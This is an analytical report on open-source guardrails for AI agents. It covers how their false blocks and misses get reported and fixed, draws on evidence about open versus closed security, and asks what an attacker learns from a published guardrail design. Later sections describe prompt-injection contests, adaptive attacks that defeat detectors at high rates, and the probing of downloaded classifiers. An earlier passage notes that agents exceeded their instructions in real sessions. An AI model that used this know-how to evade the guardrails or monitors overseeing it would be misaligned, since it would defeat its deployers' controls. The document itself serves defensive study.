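The toolkit's early fixes came largely from systematic checks. By early April, the changelog listed 43 resolved vulnerabilities from a public database, 44 resolved alerts from code scanners and 29 fixes that followed a security audit. One release closed 15 issues within 72 hours of the first analysis. This is fast, but it excludes the time before the analysis, and a deployer's problem may exist for weeks before anyone reports it. The only entry that mentions edge cases concerns tests for a command-line program.

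Other changelog entries fix faults that a deployer could well have run into, such as errors when several processes used the same data at once. These entries have issue numbers but don't name who reported the problem, so deployers may have reported some of them. But nearly all of them date from before Microsoft's public announcement on 2 April, and few outsiders had tried the toolkit by then. The changelog shows that Microsoft's team could fix known problems quickly, but not whether later users reported new ones.

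The first outside contributions that Microsoft named at launch were a module for analysing failures and an integration with another Microsoft framework. Contributions like these let more people use the tool, and those users may later find edge cases. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an older open-source toolkit for controlling language-model applications, similarly includes ready-made integrations with products from companies such as ActiveFence and Cleanlab. Vendors have a commercial reason to write or maintain these integrations, but nobody earns anything by reporting an edge case, such as a card-number pattern that also matches an order number.

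Even the popularity of Meta's LlamaFirewall is hard to measure. Meta keeps it in a larger repository, PurpleLlama, with other security tools and tests, so someone who stars the repository may never have looked at the firewall.

### How older projects collect errors

The OWASP Core Rule Set is a free collection of rules that web application firewalls use to recognise attacks on websites. Its volunteers were dealing with false alarms long before AI agents had guardrails. When they released version 3 in 2016, they said a default installation produced over 90% fewer false alarms than version 2. Much of the reduction came from sorting the rules into four "paranoia levels" and switching on only the least strict level by default, so the figure doesn't mean that the volunteers had corrected 90% of the faulty rules. Deployers who turn on the stricter rules have to handle the extra false alarms themselves.

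The project also publishes sets of exceptions for popular programs such as WordPress and Nextcloud, whose normal traffic triggers some of the rules. These fixes are too specific for everyone but too common for each deployer to write alone. Agent tools could do the same for widely used services. An exception for the reference numbers of a large bank or shipping company could help hundreds of deployers, while one for a single supplier's order numbers would help almost nobody.

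In 2022, the Core Rule Set project took part in a bug bounty, which pays researchers for the flaws they report, and received many attacks that its rules failed to stop. Version 4, released in February 2024, included many of the resulting fixes. The bounty revealed problems that ordinary users hadn't noticed, but volunteers still had to write and test the fixes, and each stricter rule could block more legitimate requests.

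SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, avoids much of the problem of sharing confidential logs. It gives each email points for the rules it matches and by default treats a total of five or more as spam. To set the points, volunteers run the rules on their own mail, which they have already sorted by hand into spam and legitimate messages. They upload a record of which rules each message matched, but don't have to upload the messages. A program then looks for the point values that best separate spam from legitimate mail.

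The hand-sorted mail includes spam that the filter would have let through, so missed spam is as easy to count as wrongly blocked mail. But this method depends on regular work by the volunteers. SpamAssassin's update process requires at least 150,000 spam messages and 150,000 legitimate ones before it publishes new scores, so too few contributions can delay an update. The scores also fit the contributors' mail best, so a company that receives very different mail may get worse results.

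CrabTrap already has most of what a similar scheme would need, because it can replay old requests against a new policy. If Brex extended replay to new versions of the judge, a deployer could test a new version on a sample of hand-labelled requests and send back only the number of false blocks and misses. Brex would learn whether the new version was better without seeing anybody's payments. It wouldn't learn why the judge got a particular request wrong, so an engineer would still need to write examples of the most serious errors.

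Companies that sell rules for a security tool can use the income to pay staff who also review free ones. Snort, which looks for attacks in network traffic, has a free community rule set and one for subscribers. Cisco maintains Snort, and its Talos security group tests the community rules before release. Paying subscribers get Talos's own rules immediately, and registered users who don't pay get them 30 days later. Users of Suricata, a similar program, can choose between free and paid sets of Emerging Threats rules from the security company Proofpoint.

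EasyList, the most widely used list of rules for blocking web advertisements, has millions of users who can report errors. *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu, Xing and colleagues, 2019) examined nine years of changes to the list and the error reports from the same period. Half of the false blocks went undiscovered for more than a month. Many reports of missed advertisements were wrong, and the editors ignored many others. False blocks on a web page are fairly visible, so the developers of a small agent tool with far fewer users can hardly count on hearing about theirs within a week.

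A list can also fill up with fixes that no longer help. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2020), in *Who Filters the Filters*, applied EasyList to 10,000 websites and found that 90.16% of its resource-blocking rules had no benefit in common browsing. Contributors kept adding rules and rarely removed any. Some of the unused rules may matter on sites outside the sample, since a crowd should be good at finding rare cases. But the paper's proposed changes improved desktop ad-blocking speed by 62.5% while keeping over 99% of the blocking, so most users would lose little from a shorter active list.

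Old exceptions in an agent guardrail could be worse than old blocking rules. An exception added for a service that has since changed or closed may still allow requests that the tool should now stop, while a blocking rule that matches nothing only wastes a little time. A maintainer who accepts many deployers' exceptions therefore needs to know which ones are still in use, and only the deployers' logs contain that information.

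### Reports take time to read

Reports from two researchers led to fixes in TruffleHog, an open-source program that searches code and other data for leaked credentials. TruffleHog checks whether a credential still works by contacting the service it belongs to. The researchers found that someone who controlled the scanned material could influence where some of those requests went. Leon explains in *Contributor Spotlight* that the developers fixed all the reported cases and credited both researchers. TruffleHog updates itself by default, so most users were soon running the corrected version.

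One of the researchers, Gaëtan Ferry, works at GitGuardian, which also sells a tool for finding leaked credentials, so even a competitor may help improve an open tool. The developers didn't classify the reports as vulnerabilities, because neither researcher had shown a practical way to cause harm, but they made the changes as a precaution. All three reports came from people who had studied the program closely, so they support the alliance's argument about outside reviewers better than Franceschi's argument about deployers, who would encounter problems without looking for them.

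TruffleHog is made by a security company that can assign people to such work. Not every project responds in time. The programmer Simon Willison describes how the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, didn't promptly handle a privately reported flaw, which let an attacker use it to publish an altered version of the program. The altered version only installed OpenClaw, but the attacker could have done much worse.

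The projects that receive the most reports often receive the least useful ones. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program built into a vast number of other products. He wrote in July 2025 that curl was receiving about two security reports a week, that about a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop", and that only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team usually spent at least half an hour each on a report. At that rate, the team would spend about 33 hours on the 19 false reports received for each real one.

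Curl had been paying for valid reports since 2019. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000. Stenberg ended it at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit badly researched claims. The project still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.

By April 2026, Stenberg said that curl was getting much less slop but was instead receiving a flood of security reports, many of them very good, and that he was spending hours a day on them. This is a better problem to have, but good reports take longer to deal with because they lead to fixes, tests and releases. Curl now lacked people with time to repair faults, rather than people who could find real ones.

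Agent tools have had similar trouble from the start. According to Microsoft's *Contributor governance*, some people file issues and pull requests to advertise their own products. Others get a small change accepted and then cite it as a credential in issues at dozens of other projects. In March 2026, Microsoft began requiring a maintainer's approval for every outside pull request. It also tells contributors to prefer changes to documentation or examples where those are enough. These precautions are reasonable for a security tool, but they add to the maintainers' work, and corrections to the policy engine need the most careful review.

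Rubin Lake counted 265 open issues in the toolkit's repository. Many may be feature requests or the developers' own plans rather than neglected edge cases, but a report about the manufacturer's odd order number would still compete with them for the developers' attention. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Community* page lists monthly office hours where anyone can ask questions, which may help a deployer who isn't sure whether a problem is worth reporting.

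More maintainers from other companies would help too. In April 2026, the toolkit's creator, imran-siddique (2026), proposed the toolkit as a project for the Open Source Security Foundation, and at least one outside contributor supported the idea. Rubin Lake wrote in a later review that the promised move to a foundation had not happened. Competitors may be more willing to lend engineers to a project that Microsoft doesn't own, though the move itself wouldn't add staff.

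### Edge cases without reports from deployers

A vendor can collect failures automatically through telemetry, which is data that software sends back about its own use. Anthropic's review of flagged Claude Code sessions is an example. Telemetry spares users the work of writing a report and covers those who would never write one. If a user approves an action just after the guardrail blocked it, that suggests the block was a mistake. There is no such signal when the guardrail allows an action it should have blocked, so someone still has to look for those failures.

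Open-source tools can include telemetry, but many deployers choose a self-hosted proxy to keep their data in-house. A maintainer could ask for less data, such as the name of the rule that fired and whether a person later overruled it. With that information from fifty companies, the maintainer could see that people often overruled the card-number rule, but an engineer would still have to explain that order numbers were triggering it.

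Competitions are better than deployers at finding missed attacks, because every attacker has a stated goal and the organisers can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, made an agent break its policy. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay, Salem and colleagues, 2025) collected 208,095 different attacks on a simulated email assistant from 839 people. A single deployer would probably never see that many attacks in its own logs.

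The organisers have to invent the scenarios, though. Contestants also have no reason to look for false blocks, such as an honest invoice that the guardrail stops, because they win no prizes for finding them. A maintainer who used only competition results would have the opposite problem from one who relied on complaints, and would keep making the tool stricter without hearing about the legitimate work it blocked.

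Language models can produce test cases of both kinds at little expense. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer, Lukošiūtė and colleagues (2022) used models to generate 154 sets of test questions, and human reviewers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but not for measuring a very low error rate, such as the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic reported for auto mode. If even 2% of the test cases labeled harmless were actually harmful, a guardrail with a real false-block rate of 0.4% that correctly blocked them would appear to have a rate of about 2.4%.

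Generated attacks may also be easier to recognise than real mistakes. Anthropic's judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of the 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The real actions mostly involved an agent exceeding its instructions, so the two sets tested different things. Even so, a team with only the synthetic set would have greatly underestimated how often its judge missed the dangerous actions its own employees had encountered.

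A real report can make generated tests more useful. Once the maintainer knows about the manufacturer's order numbers, they could ask a model for other harmless numbers that resemble payment card numbers. The results might include the serial numbers that identify mobile phones, which have fifteen digits and end in a Luhn check digit, as American Express card numbers do. A pattern that tests only the length and the check digit would confuse the two. The maintainer could then fix the pattern before the proxy stops a phone retailer's agent from ordering stock.

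## Has publishing source code made other software more secure?

The Open Secure AI Alliance expects independent readers to find weaknesses that a tool's developers overlooked. Programmers have made the same claim about open-source software since the late 1990s, and researchers have tested it on operating systems, browsers and web servers. They haven't found either open or closed code to be reliably more secure. Security seems to depend more on how much effort people put into looking for flaws than on whether the code is public.

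### Linus's law

The programmer Eric Raymond studied how volunteers built the Linux operating system. In *Release Early, Release Often*, he wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. He meant that if enough people test a program and help to develop it, one of them will soon pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds replied that the person who finds the problem is often not the one who sees how to fix it, and that finding it is harder.

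The law assumes that the people looking are like the early users of Linux, who ran into bugs in their own work, could read the code and wanted the bugs fixed. A vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, rarely disrupts ordinary work, so someone usually has to search for it deliberately. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) studied the Chromium browser and found only a weak link between the ordinary bugs in a file and the vulnerabilities later found in it. A project may therefore be bad at finding vulnerabilities even if its users reliably report crashes.

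Raymond's law also leaves out the attackers, who can read the same code and have no reason to report what they find.

### Why openness might make no difference

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson included the attackers in a mathematical model. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) starts from a standard model of how testing improves software. Each flaw *i* has its own discovery rate, *E*ᵢ, and the chance that it is still hidden after *t* hours of testing is e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). Testers find the easy flaws first and developers fix them, so the flaws that remain are increasingly hard to find. In a large program, the combined rate at which the remaining flaws cause failures is roughly:

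Σ *E*ᵢ · e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*) ≈ *K*/*t*

*K* depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate, so an attacker needs twice as long to find a way in.

Now suppose the code is closed, and that this makes every flaw λ times harder to find for testers and attackers alike. Each *E*ᵢ becomes *E*ᵢ/λ, and the failure rate becomes:

Σ (*E*ᵢ/λ) · e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*/λ) ≈ (1/λ) · *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

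The two λs cancel. For example, let *K* be 1 and λ be 4, and suppose testers spend 10,000 hours on the program. If the source is open, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find the next flaw. If it is closed, the testers find only what they would have found in 2,500 hours with the source. An attacker with the source would then need 2,500 hours to find the next flaw, but without it the search takes four times as long, or 10,000 hours.

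A company can gain an advantage by letting its own engineers read the code while keeping it from everyone else. Anderson argues that this advantage hardly matters for a big commercial product, because tens of thousands of outside users soon test it far more than the engineers did.

A small tool might not have those users. If its engineers do all the testing, and spend 10,000 hours on it with the source, an attacker without the source needs 40,000 hours. Publishing the code cuts the attacker's time to 10,000 hours, and outsiders would have to add 30,000 hours of testing to make up the loss. In this model, publication improves security only if it attracts additional testing of more than (λ − 1) times the hours the engineers have already spent.

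Anderson's proof assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them at once. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson lists many ways in which real software differs from this, including:

- Attackers and defenders work at different speeds. When someone publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can quickly check whether it works on open code. Vendors can be slow to respond, and an old study found that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them.
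- Many users install fixes late, because an update may break something. Anderson thought most network attacks of the time used published flaws for which a fix already existed.
- Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them. Few will study a dull component as closely as a hostile government might.
- Rare flaws favour attackers. If a program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, an attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours has about a one in a thousand chance of finding that same flaw.
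- Flaws can be related. Banks used obscure processors to protect cash machine PINs for some 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in 2000, others soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.
- Programmers may take more care when they expect strangers to read their code, which would lower *K*. Companies may also keep quiet about a flaw until someone threatens to publish it.

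Most items on this list could help either side, depending on the program. Anderson suggested studying code that had split into an open and a closed version, since both would start with the same flaws. The best-known studies use weaker comparisons.

### Comparing open products with closed ones

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared eight open and nine closed products, using the vulnerabilities published for each one up to January 2009. He then checked which of them still had no fix a month later. Four pairs of products do the same job:

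| Product | Open or closed | Published vulnerabilities | Still without a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | Open | 167 | 20% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | Closed | 74 | 66% |
| Thunderbird 1 | Open | 110 | 5% |
| Outlook Express 6 | Closed | 23 | 65% |
| Apache 2 | Open | 80 | 26% |
| IIS 5 | Closed | 83 | 48% |
| OpenOffice 2 | Open | 19 | 21% |
| Microsoft Office 2003 | Closed | 99 | 4% |

Microsoft made all four closed products in the table, and its record ranged from excellent for Office to poor for Internet Explorer. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open. The typical open product had no fix for 17.6% of its vulnerabilities, compared with 30.4% for the typical closed one, and no open product did as badly as Internet Explorer.

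Schryen found no statistically significant difference in the severity of vulnerabilities between open and closed products, but with 17 products his test could have detected only a large difference. In the typical closed product, 46% of the vulnerabilities were highly severe, compared with 30% in the typical open product. A gap that big would arise by chance about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence in favour of open source, and it doesn't establish that the two are equally secure.

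The study can't isolate the effect of publishing the code because the products also differ in size, age and number of users, and more people may have been attacking Windows than Debian. Schryen could count only published vulnerabilities, so a company that quietly fixes what its own staff find will have a shorter list than an open project that announces everything.

### Does having more developers help?

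Meneely and Williams (2009) used change records from the open-source Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 to compare how many developers had worked on each file with whether it had known vulnerabilities. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files with fewer developers. Their follow-up, *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law* (2010), added the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark. In all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four times as likely to contain a vulnerability.

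This result is not a reason for a project to turn contributors away. Large, complicated files need work from more people, and they would probably have more flaws whoever wrote them. Researchers and attackers may also examine important files more closely. But the result does distinguish people who read code from people who change it, whom Raymond's law groups together. A deployer who reports a wrong verdict acts as a reader, while one who submits a new feature adds code that somebody else has to check.

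### Do attackers move faster against open code?

Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied attacks instead of flaws. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he analysed two years of records from 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks, whose intrusion detection systems had raised 400 million alerts. He matched the alerts to known vulnerabilities and classified the affected products as open or closed source. Attempts to exploit flaws in open source software began about three days sooner than for closed source software, and the attacks spread to roughly 50% more of the targets.

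Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, thought a better analysis of the same data would reverse the result. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, Aitel (2010) argued that a single popular flaw in the blogging software WordPress could skew the study's result. He also noted that Microsoft releases many fixes together, so an attacker needs to build an attack for only one of them, whereas open-source projects tend to publish fixes one at a time. That would make flaws in open-source software look more attractive to attackers even if access to the source didn't help them.

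Some of the difference may still be real, since the fix for an open program shows exactly which lines were wrong. But the study starts with flaws that somebody has already found, so it leaves out any that readers of the source removed earlier. Ransbotham accounts for this in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, suggesting that openness may help before a release and do harm after it. According to Xakep.ru (2010), he also stopped short of calling open source less secure.

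Few vulnerabilities attract attackers. Dark Reading's *Flaws Found in Some Open Source Projects Exploited More Often* describes an analysis by the security company RiskSense of 2,694 vulnerabilities in 54 open-source projects. Only 89 (3.3%) had published attack code, but the share was at least 10% in the most targeted projects. Two projects with the same number of flaws can therefore carry very different risks.

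### Do the flaws run out?

If readers find flaws faster than developers add them, old code should become safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted this because the data he had were consistent with people finding flaws at a constant rate for years. He drew a conclusion that Anderson called disturbing: if so many flaws remain that fixing one hardly helps, announcing a flaw could do more harm than good, because users who haven't installed the fix become easy targets.

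Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them, and found that 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these older flaws fell from 55 in the first three and a half years to 32 in the last four. But half of the 87 took at least 2.6 years to find, and the true median must be higher because some old flaws were still undiscovered.

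Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities, so reports could also have fallen because researchers lost interest in OpenBSD. The developers had also carried out an extensive security audit before the study began. Much of the project's record is therefore the result of organised work, which makes it a poor test of what casual readers of the code find.

Later studies disagree about other projects. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat, and found no sign that fixes were becoming rarer. *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, published in XRDS, analyzed many projects and found no general rise or fall in security bugs from version to version, although some projects had a strong trend.

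In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of Firefox. They found that both programs had become less vulnerable with age, but newer developers weren't necessarily writing safer code. Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code as OpenBSD, a gap that openness can't explain because both programs' source code is public.

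Firefox's vulnerabilities did have shorter lifetimes on average. Shi and colleagues suggest that its larger developer community, public test versions and well-run bug tracker may be the reason. This partly supports Raymond, but none of these studies includes a closed version of the same program, so none can show how long the flaws would have lasted if outsiders had been unable to read the code.

### Who was reading OpenSSL?

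OpenSSL is a free software library that much of the web uses to encrypt connections. In March 2012, its developers released a version with a flaw, later named Heartbleed, that let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and the public learned of it in April 2014. The internet monitoring company Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

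Vast numbers of people relied on OpenSSL during those two years, and any of them could have read the code. Hardly any had a reason to, because their connections worked normally. Heavy use therefore did a lot to test whether OpenSSL worked but very little to test its security. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Another member of the project had reviewed the faulty change before release and missed the mistake.

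Heartbleed doesn't show that closed code would have been safer. In November 2014, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows that, according to IBM's researchers, had been in the code for at least 19 years.

After Heartbleed, large technology companies began paying for work on OpenSSL, and more researchers examined it. The number of reported vulnerabilities rose sharply, even though the code was probably getting better. A high count can therefore mean that more people are examining the code, which is another reason to be wary of comparing programs' security by the number of vulnerabilities reported.

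Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed. It runs fuzzers continuously on open-source programs at Google's expense and reports failures through coordinated disclosure. By May 2025, according to Google, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects. Anyone could read the code that contained these vulnerabilities, but the fuzzers caught some of them soon after a developer introduced them, so readers had little time to notice those.

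Open licences made the work easier, because Google could test other people's programs without buying them or negotiating for the code. But software companies can also pay to fuzz their own closed products, and many do. The total also doesn't measure how many flaws are left. In 2024, a fuzzing test that Google wrote with the help of a language model found a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades.

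### Coding flaws and misjudgements

Much of a guardrail is ordinary software. CrabTrap decrypts traffic, stores logs and has administration pages, and its developers can make the same kinds of mistakes in these parts as OpenSSL's did, so the evidence from older software is a fair guide to them. Brex can't assume that strangers have checked the code just because they could have. Someone needs to pay for testing, and deployers need to install the fixes. Anderson's model makes publication look worst for a young tool with few outside testers, at least until it attracts more of them. AI systems that look for bugs may make testing much cheaper.

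A guardrail can also fail when its code has no mistakes. The proxy that stops the manufacturer's payments is working as programmed, and an LLM judge can approve a leak even if its code is correct. The studies of older software don't count such misjudgements.

A fuzzer can recognise a crash without knowing what the program is for, but it can't recognise a wrong verdict unless a person has first labelled the request as harmless or harmful. Two deployers may label the same request differently, as with the Slack messages that Garner Health blocks. Such requests have no single right answer, so nobody will find the fix obvious, contrary to Raymond's law.

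Anderson's proof also assumes that developers never put a flaw back in. That is only roughly true of ordinary code and much less true of a guardrail, where fixing a false block can cause new misses. More testing should still help, but there is no reason to expect a guardrail's error rate to fall in proportion to the amount of testing, as the failure rate does in Anderson's model.

There is also little reason to expect a judge's mistakes to run out. Most of OpenBSD's code stayed the same for years while people searched it, whereas a judge continually has to assess new services and new attacks, and its verdicts may change as soon as the deployer switches to another model.

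LinuxInsider reports that Ransbotham also found that attackers were more likely to exploit a flaw, and did so sooner, when a signature for it was available. A signature is a pattern that a security product uses to recognise an attack, much like a static rule in a guardrail. Ransbotham suggested that attackers were working backwards from the signatures to learn how to exploit the flaws. Part of the effect may arise because he counted attacks using intrusion detection systems, which mostly recognise the attacks they have signatures for. Security companies may also write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to use.

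Even if Ransbotham is right, attackers learned from those signatures about a weakness in another program, and installing that program's fix would end the danger. But a guardrail's published rules describe what the guardrail itself will stop, and attackers can learn from them for as long as deployers use those rules.

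## What does an attacker gain from reading a guardrail's design?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher's method must not need to be secret and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Its security should come from the key, a short secret that users can remember and change whenever they like. Most civilian encryption today uses published methods with secret keys.

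The principle tells designers to assume that the enemy knows the system, for practical reasons. An army can't hide a cipher that thousands of soldiers use, because some of them will lose their papers or take bribes. If the enemy learns a key, the army can pick a new one in minutes, but replacing a whole cipher could take years. The principle doesn't require designers to publish the system, so a company could accept the principle and still keep its guardrail closed as an extra precaution.

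A good key is hard to guess, easy to change, and different for each user. Some of the tools that restrain an agent depend on a secret with these properties, while others have no comparable secret.

### Looking for the key in each layer

A sandbox fits Kerckhoffs's principle well. The manufacturer could announce exactly what its payments agent can reach, and the operating system would still block everything else. The keys are the passwords and credentials that let someone change those limits, and the manufacturer can replace them quickly. An attacker who read the design would learn that the bank is the only outside address worth targeting, which helps with planning but doesn't grant access. The sandbox's code can still have bugs.

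A list of forbidden patterns has no secret key, so anyone can copy Pipelock's patterns and test on their own computer what they match. Once an attacker has the list, it protects the deployer only against the forms of the forbidden behaviour that the patterns cover, and they rarely cover all of them. A list of permitted destinations protects much better after an attacker has read it, because an attacker who knows that the proxy allows the bank's address still can't reach any other address.

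Deployers can add private patterns, which are a little like keys because they are easy to change and differ between companies. But attackers can easily guess many of them. For example, an attacker would expect a payments company to look for account numbers in outgoing traffic.

A trained classifier has no separate key either. Every deployer who downloads the same version gets the same weights. An attacker with a copy can test as many messages as they like without anyone noticing, and can usually see each message's exact score as well as its classification. If attackers learn to evade the classifier, the developer has to train a new version and every deployer has to install it.

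An LLM judge falls between a sandbox and a classifier. CrabTrap's code is public, but each deployer writes its own policy and can keep its choice of model secret. These are only partial secrets. If an attacker can narrow the model down to 20 candidates, hiding the choice makes testing at most 20 times as much work. By comparison, a 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

The policy's exact wording is much harder to guess than which model is used, but the attacker may not need it, because any payments agent probably has a rule like "pay only for goods we ordered". Rewriting the policy also protects less than changing a key. The new version still has to approve legitimate invoices and refuse fraudulent ones, so much of what an attacker learned about the old one will still be true.

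### Public rules for detecting intruders

The best measurements of what happens to published patterns come from software that predates AI agents. Many companies use security information and event management (SIEM) systems, which collect records from their computers and search them for signs of an intrusion. Sigma is a large public collection of rules for these systems, and volunteers constantly revise it. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) tested how many of Sigma's rules an intruder could evade.

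They tested 292 rules that detect suspicious programs starting on Windows, the most common type of rule in the collection. For each rule, they reproduced the behaviour it should detect, then looked for a variation that had the same effect without triggering the rule. They fully evaded 110 rules and partly evaded another 19, which together make up 44% of the 292. They suspected that 51 more could be evaded but couldn't confirm it. They also made sure that their variations didn't trigger any other rule in the collection.

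The study did not compare public rules with secret ones. If a company's own engineers had written the 292 rules in the same style and kept them private, they would presumably have had similar gaps, and some intruders would have slipped through by accident. Uetz and colleagues say the gaps are inherent in the method, because no author can anticipate every variation of an attack. Publication lets an intruder find the gaps in advance. An intruder who can't read the rules has to experiment inside the victim's network, where each wrong guess may raise an alarm.

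Reading the rules also helps an intruder choose what to do. Suppose an intrusion takes five actions, each covered by a different rule, and 44% of rules can be evaded. If the intruder picked the actions at random, the chance that all five rules could be evaded would be under 2%. An intruder who has read the rules can pick five actions whose rules can be evaded. Adding more rules is therefore less effective against intruders who have read them, although they still have to guess correctly that the victim uses Sigma.

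Defenders gained from the openness too. The researchers found that 12 of the 292 rules didn't detect what their authors intended, and their reports led to fixes for four of them. They also built an open-source program, AMIDES, that learns from the public rules and looks for activity that resembles a known attack without matching any rule. They tested it on 512 of their own evasions and four weeks of records from a network with more than 50,000 users. It detected 70% of the evasions with no false alerts. An intruder who had studied AMIDES might well evade it more often, since the researchers didn't design their evasions to beat it.

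A guardrail's static rules have the same weakness, and deployers' reports can only partly fix it. If a deployer reports a variation missing from a list, it can be added, but an attacker then just needs to find another.

### Open classifiers against fixed tests

Meta's LlamaFirewall includes a classifier, PromptGuard 2, and a check that uses a language model to inspect the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has redirected it. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that PromptGuard 2 outperformed comparable detectors, and that the reasoning check, though still experimental, prevented injections better than earlier approaches in general use.

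Meta runs LlamaFirewall in production, so it has accepted that attackers can download and study a tool that protects its own agents. Chennabasappa and colleagues say they released it so that others could use it and help address the new risks that agents create. Deployers can also write a pattern or a prompt to add private checks that aren't in the public version.

Outsiders have tested several other open guardrails. For *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, the software company Mozilla.ai ran open classifiers on more than 30,000 examples of injected instructions in emails and tables, along with about 11,000 harmless prompts. PIGuard did best overall, catching 96% of the injections in emails and 94% in tables. Sentinel caught 82% in emails but only 2% in tables, which matters to deployers whose agents read spreadsheets.

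Mozilla.ai's figures imply that PIGuard flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless prompts, and that the classifiers that caught every injection flagged more than half. Mozilla.ai nevertheless concluded that PIGuard was permissive enough to let harmless prompts through. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset and weren't emails or tables, so the rate on a company's real mail could be much lower, but a company would soon remove a guardrail that stopped its payments agent at one in four legitimate invoices.

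Mozilla.ai also tested two small language models as judges of whether an agent had called the right function with the right details. Neither was reliable, although their developers hadn't built them for this task. One of them, FlowJudge, often gave different verdicts when it judged the same examples again. An attacker can't predict such a judge's verdicts exactly, but that unpredictability protects a system much less well than a secret key would. A judge that wrongly approves a harmful request one time in ten, independently each time, has about an 88% chance of approving it at least once in 20 attempts.

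### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers may study the guardrail they face, whereas the injections in Mozilla.ai's test weren't written to beat PIGuard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (a user's attempts to make a model produce content that its developer forbids). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of them. Against one defence, it rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adapted ones.

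Four of the 12 were detectors that screen text separately from the main model. The table compares Mozilla.ai's fixed tests with the results that Nasr and colleagues got with adaptive attacks:

| Detector | Availability | Injections caught in fixed tests | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Open | 94–96% | 71% |
| Protect AI | Open | 0–58%, depending on version and format | over 90% |
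| PromptGuard | Open | not tested | over 90% |
| Model Armor | Closed | not tested | over 90% |

The two columns come from different tasks, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Even so, PIGuard's result on a fixed test was a poor predictor of its performance against a determined attacker.

Google keeps Model Armor's design private, but Model Armor did no better than the open detectors. PIGuard, which anyone can download, held up best. Its resistance may have come partly from flagging so many inputs, but the comparison doesn't suggest that closed detectors are harder to evade. The attackers in these tests saw each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which was apparently enough to evade Model Armor without its weights.

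Nasr and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. One defence, MELON, depends partly on an instruction that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no explicit knowledge of MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the implementation. The share of failed attacks fell from 24% to 5%, so publication removed about four-fifths of the protection MELON still gave.

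This is a large loss for anyone relying on MELON, but 24% was already poor protection. Both figures come from tests in which the attacker could make many attempts and learn from the results. An attacker with only one attempt and no feedback would probably do much worse without the design, and might gain far more from reading it. The experiment covered one defence protecting one model, so other designs could lose more or less protection.

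More than 500 people attacked the defences in an online contest, with limited information and feedback. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated method succeeded in 69% of them. Hiding a defence's design evidently doesn't stop all skilled attackers.

The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and weren't trying to measure how hard each defence was to beat, so a success rate above 90% doesn't mean that nine out of ten malicious emails in a company's inbox would work. They think detectors are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what an ordinary deployer receives. They also advise researchers to publish the code for their defences so that others can test them properly.

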